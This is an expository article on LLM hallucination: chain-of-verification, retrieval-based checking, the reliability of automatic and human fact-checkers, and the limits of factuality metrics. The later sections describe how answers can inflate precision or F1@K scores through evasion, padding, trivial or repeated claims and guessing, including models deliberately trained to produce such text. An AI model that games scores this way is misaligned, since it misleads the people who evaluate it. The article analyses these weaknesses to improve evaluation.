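Repeated sampling can flag the Lindgren Medal as suspicious, but somebody still has to rewrite the biography. Chain-of-verification has the model do both jobs. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Suppose *Mosses of the Baltic* really appeared in 1969. The four steps might then go like this:

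1. The model drafts the biography of Marta Ilves, including the false claim that the book appeared in 1974.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test the claims, such as "When was *Mosses of the Baltic* published?"
3. It answers the questions. Asked only about the book, it gives 1969.
4. It rewrites the biography using the questions and answers.

One model performs every step without a search engine or extra training. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. For biographies, the last prompt introduces the answers with the words "From another source", although the model wrote them itself.

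The new biography may still lack the right date. For biographies, the model is prompted to build on facts that the draft and the check answers agree on, and here the two dates conflict, so the model will probably name the book without giving a year. The conflict also doesn't show which date is wrong. If the draft had the right date and the check answer had the wrong one, the model could delete a true claim.

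### Why the model shouldn't see its draft

If the model's prompt includes its draft with the words "published in 1974", it may copy the year when it answers the question. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four ways of running the third step, which differ mainly in what the prompt includes.

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers the date question | Prompts needed for seven questions |
|---|---|---|
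| Joint | the draft, the questions and any earlier answers | 3 |
| Two-step | the questions and any earlier answers | 4 |
| Factored | only this question | 10 |
| Factor and revise | only this question, with a separate comparison afterwards | 17 |

The counts include the draft and the rewrite, and assume that the model writes all its questions at once. In the factor-and-revise variant, the model uses an additional prompt for each question to compare the original claim with the new answer and label them consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The model then doesn't have to find the conflicts during the final rewrite. The factored prompts can run at the same time, so they mostly add computation rather than delay.

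*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the factored variant to mathematics, on the same reasoning that a model that can't see its solution is more likely to catch a mistake than to rationalise it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, uses a version with an instruction not to let previous responses influence the answer. On its own, such an instruction would be a weaker safeguard than hiding the draft from the model.

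### The 2023 results

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta that is long out of date. The first task asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, and the researchers compared the answers with the database Wikidata. A second set of lists came from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The other tasks were answering short questions that have several answers and writing the biographies used for FActScore. A dash marks a variant with no reported result.

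| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wikipedia category lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Short questions, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Biographies, facts per answer | 16.6 | 12.8 | – | 11.7 | 12.3 |

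Hiding the draft helped on every task, though sometimes only slightly. In the biographies, switching from the joint to the factored variant added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. Checking for conflicts seems to have helped more there than preventing the model from copying its draft.

The researchers point out that the revised Llama biographies scored 71.4, higher than PerplexityAI's 61.6, even though PerplexityAI had a search engine. But both scores come from FActScore's combined LLaMA verifier, which underrated PerplexityAI by almost ten points. It may have underrated the revised biographies too, so it's unclear which system was more accurate. Even with this verifier, PerplexityAI scored higher on very rare facts.

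### How much of the gain comes from deleting things?

With the two-step variant, precision on the Wikidata lists doubled only because the lists got much shorter. Over the 56 questions, false names fell from roughly 165 to 38 (2.95 to 0.68 per answer), and correct names fell from roughly 33 to 21 (0.59 to 0.38 per answer). An average of 0.38 correct names means that at least 62% of the final lists contained none.

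The trade was better on the category lists. The factored variant cut false names from 4.05 to 1.52 per answer, while correct ones barely moved, from 0.55 to 0.52. (Those counts imply a precision of about 0.25, not the reported 0.22, so they may contain an error.)

On short questions, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46 with the factored variant. Deleting items can't raise recall, so the revised answers must have included correct items that the drafts had missed.

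For biographies, multiplying the score by the number of facts gives a rough count of the supported ones. The average draft had about 9.3 supported facts and 7.3 unsupported ones. After factor and revise, it had about 8.8 and 3.5. The method removed about half of the unsupported facts and roughly one in twenty of the supported ones. The plain factored variant was less selective and left only about 7.5 supported facts.

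Shortening a biography doesn't necessarily raise its score this much. When the researchers cut the long biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, that model's FActScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7.

### Are narrow questions really easier?

Chain-of-verification rests on the assumption that a model answers a narrow question more accurately than it states the same fact in passing. In one of Dhuliawala and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When they asked where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

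"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" argues that models answer short check questions more accurately than they state facts in longer answers. Its main evidence is that only about 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were correct, while Llama answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. These figures measure different skills. Listing politicians born in Boston requires recalling people from a city, while the check question requires recalling the birthplace of a given person. A model could show this gap and still state a birthplace as accurately in the middle of a biography as in answer to a check question.

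For a fairer test, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five questions on each of 600 topics and put them to 16 small models, both separately and as one combined request for each topic (*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*). Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth.

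Errors also tended to come in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with about 45% when no error came just before it. This fits the idea that false text leads to more false text. But half of the topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a model that has little information about a topic will get several facts wrong in a row even if one error doesn't cause the next.

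The assumption therefore seems right, but there is limited room for improvement. The separate and combined answers were both right or both wrong for 73–78% of the facts, and for every model, both were wrong more often than both were right. At 75% agreement, the published scores imply that both answers were wrong for roughly 38–63% of the facts. A narrow question could correct only some of the remaining quarter, because for the others the combined answer was the right one.

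Check questions may still detect errors that they can't fix. Ul Islam and colleagues count two wrong answers as agreeing even if they differ. In their illustration, the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE, but the short answer gives "264 to 243 BCE" and the long answer gives "264 to 241 AD". Comparing the two answers would reveal the conflict, and the model could then drop the dates without knowing the correct ones.

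### Errors that slip past the questions

If the model learned from its training text that *Mosses of the Baltic* came out in 1974, which is wrong, it will probably give the same date when asked separately. The final biography then keeps the error, and a user who reads the checks will have more reason to believe it. Repeated sampling also misses errors that the model makes consistently.

The method can also fail earlier, when the model writes its questions. If none of them concerns the Lindgren Medal, that claim goes unchecked. A badly worded question can also fail to test the claim. "Why did Marta Ilves win the Lindgren Medal?" assumes that she won it, so the question passes the fabrication on to the model answering it, even though that model can't see the draft.

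Yes-or-no questions carry a similar risk. ChatGPT correctly gave July 29, 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957. With the factored variant on the category lists, precision was 0.22 when the model wrote open questions, 0.19 when it wrote yes-or-no questions and 0.16 when the questions followed a fixed yes-or-no template.

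The check question also has to test the same fact as the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe a draft that mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The model is then asked when Texas seceded from Mexico, and it answers 1836. They say the comparison step should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right because they belong to different events. A model that followed this example would reject a true claim.

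### Adding retrieval to the check questions

Outside evidence could help where the model's own knowledge is wrong, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested it as the obvious next step. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested factor and revise on two Llama 3.1 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages at the checking step.

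They scored the answers with VeriScore's F1@K, which combines factual precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum once an answer has K supported claims. Here K was between 31 and 55. The table shows the scores averaged over four sets of prompts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.3 | 52.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 53.1 | 39.8 |
| Chain-of-verification with retrieval | 55.6 | 44.2 |
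| Retrieval before writing | 59.8 | 55.8 |
| EWE | 63.4 | 57.0 |

Chain-of-verification lowered both models' scores, and the smaller model's fell sharply. Chen and colleagues say that it often produced shorter answers with high precision but much lower recall, so the lower scores don't mean that the remaining claims were less accurate. Their prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, so shorter answers were penalized.

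Retrieval at the checking step more than made up the loss for the 70B model but recovered only about a third of it for the 8B model. Both models did better when they were simply given documents before writing. A likely reason is that documents given at the start can add new facts, while those given during checking mostly help the model judge what it has already written.

Users might not like the shorter answers either. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the 70B model's checked answers to its unchecked ones in only 31–39% of comparisons. With retrieval, the figure was 23–32%.

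EWE, Chen and colleagues' own system, checks sentences while the model is still writing and has the model rewrite those with errors. EWE scored highest on the VeriScore test, but it uses VeriScore's claim extractor and verifier during writing, which gives it an advantage on that test.

Joseph (2025) proposes a version for engineering documents in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The program searches again whenever confidence in a check answer is low. It flags claims it can't verify so the user can decide about them, which is a sensible alternative to deleting them silently. However, the reported 28% gain in accuracy is not reliable evidence, because all nine numbers in the main results table also appear in Dhuliawala and colleagues' tables, where they are results for other conditions.

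Answering check questions can also make a model's output more varied or unusual. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-verification on programming problems and story writing. It found this effect in most models, typically an increase of 2–8%, with little change in how well they solved the tasks. The added variety may be useful in fiction but has no obvious value in a biography.

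### Does longer reasoning do the same job?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and may check their own guesses as they do. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had 14 of these models, including GPT-5, answer factual questions from memory with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and several models gave more false answers.

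Much of the change came from how often the models answered. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93.1% of the errors that disappeared were replaced by declining to answer, not by correct answers.

In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of that date, which was wrong. As in the joint variant, the model could see its earlier guess while checking it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng did not test chain-of-verification, so their results don't show whether separate, factored questions would help a reasoning model. They argue that extra computation can't supply an arbitrary fact the model never learned, such as an obscure birthday, and this limit applies to check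 questions too.

Training can also teach a model to ask itself check questions. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a short question, ask and answer a related one, and then answer the original again. If the first and last answers conflict, the model declines to answer. The researchers excluded false answers from what the model learned to imitate, so that it would learn the checking procedure but not the errors.

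The benefit varied widely between models. With one version of the training, Gemma 2 9B's false answers on trivia questions fell from 22.0% to 9.7%, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers fell slightly more than false ones, by 4.9 percentage points compared with 4.7.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability labels instead of check questions for long answers. Models learn to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps. Qwen3-8B's average F1@K over five tests rose from 65.6 to 70.6. The training labels came from VeriScore's web searches, so the model learned from outside evidence, although it doesn't use any when it answers.

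## How often are the checkers' verdicts right?

VeriScore is usually right when it accepts a claim but much less reliable when it rejects one. The most direct evidence is an audit that Amatya and colleagues published in October 2026. They sampled 300 claims, about half accepted and half rejected, that VeriScore had extracted from biographies and answers to general instructions. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts.

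For each claim, the annotators read the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. They marked a claim as supported only if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and numbers. They were not allowed to use their own knowledge or search further. If the results didn't settle the claim, the annotators chose "cannot tell", which the researchers counted as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

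Both annotators judged 261 of the claims against the web evidence. They agreed on 203 (78%, kappa 0.50), and VeriScore gave the same verdict as they did on 84% of those 203 (kappa 0.65). The 84% leaves out the 58 claims they disagreed on, which were probably harder. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, so it disagreed with each of them about as often as they disagreed with each other.

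### What a rejection means

Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These rates give the following counts for 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims.

| VeriScore's verdict | Annotators found support | Annotators found no clear support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted claims | 97 | 3 |
| 100 rejected claims | 35 | 65 |

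Judging from the published percentages, the second row is based on only about 80 claims, so the true share of correct rejections could plausibly be between 55% and 75%.

Treating "unsupported" as "fabricated" would be wrong for at least 35 of the 100 rejected claims, because the search results support them. The results neither support nor contradict many of the other 65. In Song and colleagues' original study of VeriScore, search results contradicted only 6% of the claims they did not support. At that rate, they would contradict about four of the 65.

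Another test set gives a higher share. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 11 language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators found that the evidence contradicted 250 claims and did not settle 559 others. At that rate, about 20 of the 65 would have evidence against them. The remaining 45 might be true or invented, and a reader could not tell which from the verdict.

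The audit also can't measure how often the search failed. If no result mentioned the 14 species of moss that Marta Ilves described, the annotators would choose "cannot tell" and the audit would count VeriScore's rejection as correct.

Errors of this kind lower the measured precision of an answer. In biographies by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average, or 43%. If the audit's rates hold for these biographies, the search results supported about 62% of the claims. This correction is rough because the audit mixed answers from several models and two kinds of prompt, but Amatya and colleagues also think VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

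### The same claims with different evidence

The Llama biographies were typical in scoring much lower with Wikipedia evidence than with web evidence. Amatya and colleagues found a drop of about twenty percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. The two sources led to the same verdict on only 73–76% of these models' claims. The web also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, so the gap comes from claims that the retrieved Wikipedia passages didn't cover.

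The change of source also affected the ranking. The test compared the untrained Llama model with five versions that researchers had trained to be more factual. With web evidence, the untrained model's precision was 0.351, slightly above that of two trained versions, FactGRPO (0.342) and FLAME (0.338). With Wikipedia evidence, both scored higher than the untrained model, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A third version, KnowRL, scored well below the untrained model with web evidence (0.281) and was still significantly below it with Wikipedia.

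The Wikipedia ranking may not be the better one, because the verifier's acceptances were much less reliable with Wikipedia evidence than with web evidence. Where the annotators agreed about what the Wikipedia passages showed, they confirmed 76% of the verifier's acceptances and 78% of its rejections.

The treatment of unsettled claims can matter as much as the source. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported. In *NewsBench*, a test of chatbots' answers about political news by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), fact-checkers mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true, even if the matter is ambiguous. Applying different rules to Niwa and colleagues' labels gives very different scores.

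| Rule for claims that the evidence leaves open | Share of claims counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported | 53% |
| Leave them out | 79% |
| Count them as true | 86% |

These scores all come from the same 1,738 claims and the same human labels. The annotators had an average of more than nine web pages to consult per claim, and only two claims had none, so empty searches can explain at most two of the unsettled claims.

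The first rule suits a cautious reader who wants to know what someone can confirm. The third suits a publisher looking for clear mistakes, but it gives full credit for an invented detail that no source mentions. The Lindgren Medal would pass unless a page named another winner or listed all of Ilves's awards.

### Are the human labels right?

Accuracy figures for checkers usually rest on the assumption that human labels are correct. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption while building their benchmark of claims from AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students to check reports on questions the students had written, in areas where each had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as a reversed cause or a dropped qualification.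 The others were true, narrow claims that the researchers confirmed against a cited source.

Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained a planted error. The experts must have missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they labelled correctly.

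These results probably understate how well experts do on ordinary claims. The researchers designed the errors to look like real mistakes by research programs, and the experts had to check many claims in long reports. Huang and colleagues say that checking a single difficult claim can take hours. Even so, the experts were motivated, because full payment depended on passing the hidden tests.

The experts did much better when they could review an AI checker's work. In each of three further rounds, they saw a checker's verdicts and reasons, then decided whether to revise their own labels. Each round used a stronger checker than the last, and the researchers warned the experts that the verdicts could be wrong.

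| Stage | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 60.8% |
| After reviewing the first checker | 80.4% |
| After reviewing the second | 85.3% |
| After reviewing the third | 90.9% |

In the first of these rounds, the experts corrected 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%. The published figures imply that the first checker was right about 73% of the time by itself, so the experts and the checker did better together than either did alone. Judging a specific argument with sources seems to be easier than finding the relevant evidence from scratch.

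However, the checkers influenced the revised labels. The second and third checkers were both versions of DeepFactEval, the researchers' own program, so its accuracy of 83.4% on the final benchmark measures agreement with labels that experts revised after reading its reasoning. The hidden claims avoid this problem because their answers were fixed in advance, but they make up less than a quarter of the 621 test claims. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to the tendencies of the programs used to challenge its labels.

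People without specialist knowledge are probably a weaker standard than experts. The dissertation *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* (2025), which includes the development of VeriScore, compares experts with crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. The experts judged long answers in seven fields, including history, economics and biology. Crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts reliably found, and tended to favour superficial qualities such as conciseness. A checker that agrees closely with crowd workers may therefore miss the same errors.

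Agreement between annotators also depends on the subject. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports human judgments of 958 claims from several academic fields. Kappa for factuality was 0.57 in the life sciences but only 0.06 in the arts and humanities. In the arts and humanities, annotators gave the same label 73% of the time, but the low kappa implies that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Across the fields, VeriScore matched the human judgments on 69% of claims (kappa 0.27), but annotators agreed so little in some fields that it's hard to say how many of the mismatches were VeriScore's mistakes.

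Some researchers now check the benchmarks for wrong labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), language models examine a verifier's reasoning for completeness and logical soundness, so people need to inspect only the suspicious cases. The researchers corrected the wrong labels they found and moved ambiguous claims to a separate collection. This is sensible, because a verdict can't be simply right or wrong when reasonable people read the claim in two ways.

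Huang and colleagues reviewed two older benchmarks in a similar way. DeepFactEval's measured accuracy was 84.6% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers. After the researchers examined the cases where the program and the benchmark disagreed, they raised their estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. But this kind of review can only raise the score, because it leaves out cases where the program and the benchmark made the same mistake.

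### Do the scores respond to facts or to wording?

A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. True claims often share many words with their sources, so a program that mainly measures word overlap could do well on a typical test without judging whether each claim follows from its source.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for this problem in six automatic methods that compare a summary with its source document. They trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts using only surface features such as word overlap. They labeled a summary easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six methods did worse on the hard summaries, and two older ones did much worse.

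Part of that drop was inevitable. The hard group consists of summaries whose surface features point to the wrong verdict, so any method that uses those features even a little will do worse on it. Summaries that people labelled wrongly are also likely to be in the hard group. The drop therefore suggests that the methods rely on surface features, but it doesn't show how much.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers edited summaries with known errors in two ways, either correcting the error or changing only the wording. A good method should raise the score after a correction and barely change it after a rewording. Some methods changed the score more after the rewording. Two of them, UniEval and MiniCheck, often lowered the score when the rewording used a negation to express the same meaning, such as "did not realize their test was not on that day" instead of "mistakenly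 believed their test was on that day".

Prompting GPT-4o-mini to score the summary was the most robust method. The model consistently gave higher scores to corrected summaries, and its scores changed little when summaries were reworded. But it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, each with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but contradicted it. The model wrongly preferred the true summary in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

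This tendency could help or harm a check of long answers. A verifier that has memorized a well-known fact may correctly accept it even if the search results are poor. But it may also accept an outdated fact when the results contain a newer one, or a common misconception that it and the model that wrote the answer both learned.

These tests are from 2024 and covered summaries, so they don't show how well current verifiers check claims against web evidence. Related models are still in use, though, such as the larger MiniCheck model that Magomere and colleagues used as the verifier when they trained their claim splitter in 2026.

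### Which claims are hardest to check?

Claims that need evidence from several places cause some of the largest drops in checkers' accuracy. The research reports in Huang and colleagues' benchmark contain many such claims. The table compares four checkers on this benchmark, all using GPT-4.1. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Acceptances that were right | Rejections that were right | Unsupported claims caught |
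|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 72% | 44% | 77% |
| SAFE | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-Researcher | 67% | 93% | 22% |
| DeepFactEval | 86% | 80% | 77% |

More than half of the claims that VeriScore and SAFE rejected were supported. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers using search snippets often label a claim "unsupported" when the search fails to find the right passage. GPT-Researcher rarely rejected a claim and was usually right when it did, but it accepted almost four in five of the unsupported claims. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone choosing a program to find errors.

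Claims from non-fiction books are also difficult. The dissertation on factuality evaluation describes a test in which the checker has to combine scattered evidence to judge claims from books about history and politics. On this test, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web at length, chose the right one of three labels only 63.89% of the time. Niwa and colleagues similarly found that six language models scored lower when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when the models had to choose the source themselves.

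Facts that change over time are also harder to judge. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change. They therefore gave each label a reference date, which affected the scores of some models but not others. If a checker isn't given the date an answer was written, it may compare the answer with evidence from the wrong period.

A search for a rare subject may return pages about somebody else. *R2VC* (2026), a paper on a modular fact-checking program, reports that the program's most common retrieval failure is finding passages about a similarly named person or thing. The paper also lists vague claims, such as those that don't specify a period, as a category of error.

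The evidence is less clear for claims about numbers. A statistic copied from one cited source can be easy to check, and Huang and colleagues chose such narrow claims as the true items in their hidden tests. Numbers are harder to check when sources use different definitions or periods, or when the checker has to calculate the answer. Checking the claim about annual growth in smartphone sales, for example, required finding the yearly figures and calculating the growth.

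The claims that matter most to the user can also be the hardest to verify. Niwa and colleagues separated claims that directly answer the question from those that add background. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is a direct answer, while a remark about hospital fees is background. All six models verified direct answers less accurately than background claims. Direct answers made up only a quarter of the claims, so an average over all claims partly hides this weakness. The evidence contradicted about 15% of the verifiable claims in both groups, so the direct answers weren't false more often.

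### How accurate does a checker need to be?

Using a checker to rank systems requires the least accuracy on individual claims, because errors made at the same rates on two systems shrink the gap between them without reversing it. On the research-report benchmark, DeepFactEval rejected 12% of supported claims and accepted 23% of unsupported ones. If those rates held for both systems, a true gap of ten percentage points in the share of supported claims would appear as about 6.5 points, which should still be visible over enough answers.

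A verifier can rank systems wrongly if its error rates differ between them. Suppose two systems are both 90% accurate, but the verifier rejects 12% of one system's true claims and 15% of the other's, perhaps because the second writes about more obscure subjects. The second system will score 2.7 points lower. Small differences therefore mean little unless somebody has measured the verifier's errors on both systems. The Wikipedia test fits this pattern, since the ranking changed among models that were about one point apart on web evidence, while KnowRL's seven-point deficit did not disappear.

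A checker that flags individual claims must rarely reject supported ones, especially if most claims are true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and DeepFactEval makes errors at the rates above. It would catch about 38 of the 50 but also flag 112 of the 950 supported claims. Only a quarter of its flags would be right, compared with 80% on the benchmark, where unsupported claims were much more common. For half of its flags to be right, it could reject at most about 4% of supported claims while still catching the same number of unsupported ones.

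Whether it is good enough for a quarter of the flags to be correct depends on how they are used. An editor could find three quarters of the errors by looking up the 150 flagged claims instead of all 1,000. A program that automatically deleted the flagged claims would remove about three supported claims for every unsupported one.

Certifying that a whole answer has no errors is far harder. An answer with 25 true claims passes only if the verifier accepts all 25. If the verifier has a 12% chance of rejecting each true claim, independently of the others, only about 4% of such answers will pass. For 90% to pass, it would have to reject only about 0.4% of true claims.

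The verifier would also have to catch nearly every false claim. Suppose it reaches that 0.4%, half of all answers are flawless, and the other half contain one false claim each. If it accepts 23% of false claims, about 19% of the certified answers will contain an error. To reduce that to 1%, it could accept only about 1% of false claims. None of the checkers tested above has shown error rates that low on both counts.

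Magomere and colleagues found that verdicts were less accurate on whole answers than on single sentences. They tested several ways of splitting text into claims and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts that pass and the share of unsupported texts that fail. Guessing scores 50%. With the splitting methods of FActScore and VeriScore, balanced accuracy was 73–82% on single sentences, 53–60% on whole answers by ChatGPT, and 50–52% on much longer answers by Microsoft Copilot.

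## Which answers score well without being more truthful?

Even with a perfect verifier, an answer can score well for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. Factual precision is the fraction of an answer's claims that are supported, so it rises when the answer drops unsupported claims or adds supported ones. A model can do this by saying less, stating the obvious, repeating true claims in other words, or adding filler claims, which are true and supported but don't address the question. Vague wording also helps because it leaves less to check.

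### Saying less

Cutting a claim is likely to raise precision if the claim's chance of being true is below the precision of the rest. If answers are scored only on precision, the best answer contains only the claim to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true, such as "Marta Ilves was a botanist".

Amatya and colleagues scored biographies written by six models. FAITH had the highest precision (0.374), but its biographies averaged three words. Its score also depends on the researchers' choice to give zero precision to answers with no claims. On general instructions, leaving those answers out would raise FAITH's precision from 0.101 to 0.781.

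An evasive answer can also get a high precision score. In the VeriFact study, Liu and colleagues describe a question about why English is not the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country has no federally mandated official language, but gave no reason. Every claim in the answer passed, so precision was 100%, but the answer covered only 34% of the facts on the researchers' reference list.

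Zhao and colleagues found that models add more speculative details and make more errors as their answers get longer. A shorter answer can therefore score better because a larger share of its claims is correct, but precision doesn't measure what the answer leaves out.

### F1@K: a target for the number of true claims

The usual repair is F1@K, which SAFE introduced and Song and colleagues adopted for VeriScore. If an answer has *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then:

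precision *P* = *S* ÷ *T*

recall *R* = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table shows several versions of the Ilves answer with *K* set to 10.

| Version of the answer | Supported | Total | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
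| Cut to one true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Both fabrications deleted | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Both fabrications corrected | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| As written, plus seven true facts about mosses in general | 12 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The recall term keeps extremely short answers from scoring well, but it also rewards padding. The last version still contains the invented medal and the wrong publication date, yet it scores higher than the version that corrects both. Adding seven trivial claims about Ilves, or seven rewordings of "she was a botanist", would have the same effect if the program counted each one separately.

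F1@K also encourages guessing. Below the target of *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*K* + *T*), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the original Ilves answer, this threshold is 0.29, compared with 0.71 for precision alone, so adding a claim that is probably false can raise the expected F1@K score.

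The incentive to guess is strongest when the model has no information about the subject. "I don't know who that is" contains no supported claims, so it scores 0, the same as an entirely invented biography. Any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score.

### What should K be?

*K* stands in for a list of everything a good answer should say. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses F1@K to evaluate long answers, says that defining such a list is infeasible for open-ended questions. Song and colleagues instead set *K* to the median number of claims in answers from all the models they compare, separately for each type of prompt. This count includes false claims, so a group of models that make many false claims raises the target for every model.

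Luo and colleagues set K to the median number of supported claims, which can be much lower than the median number of all claims. In Amatya and colleagues' test, for example, fewer than half of the claims in the untrained Llama model's biographies were supported. Two papers can therefore both report F1@K but use very different values of K.

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same biographies with the values of *K* that came from five different groups of models.

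| Model | *K* = 5 | *K* = 14 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 23 | *K* = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score changed by 0.11 even though its answers were identical. The lowest *K* came from a group of twelve models. Five of them were variants of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median.

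The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every value of *K*, so F1@K can still rank models if everyone uses the same *K*. But the choice of *K* can affect whether a small difference is statistically significant. FactGRPO, one of the models trained to be more factual, led the untrained model by 0.017 after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. That lead was significant at *K* = 20. Adding one more model to the group raised *K* to 23, and the lead was no longer significant.

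A single *K* also doesn't account for differences between questions, as Liu and colleagues point out. Suppose two claims fully answer a question about whether calling an ambulance is free. With *K* at 20, that answer scores only 0.18. Adding 18 true claims about hospitals would raise the score to 1.

### Trivial and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the most direct demonstration that trivial claims score well. They point out that writing "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect precision score. They then trained Mistral 7B and the much older and smaller GPT-2 to imitate bad biographies, without using the score as a reward. One version of each model stated the obvious about a person, and another kept rewording the same easy facts.

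Core, their repair, works between splitting the answer and checking the claims. The table gives scores for biographies with and without it.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, the researchers suggest, because a model needs to know at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. Under SAFE, which searches the web, Mistral's trivial biographies still scored 84.8%, compared with 61.7% for its ordinary ones.

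Core starts with a list of "bleached" claims that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A language model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true given a bleached claim, and the program turns that probability into a weight:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given a bleached claim)

If there are several bleached claims, Core uses the lowest weight that any of them gives. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely for any famous person has a weight of 0.01, while one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. Core drops claims that follow from the bleached list. From the rest, it considers sets in which no claim implies another and selects the one with the greatest total weight. The checker then calculates precision from that set.

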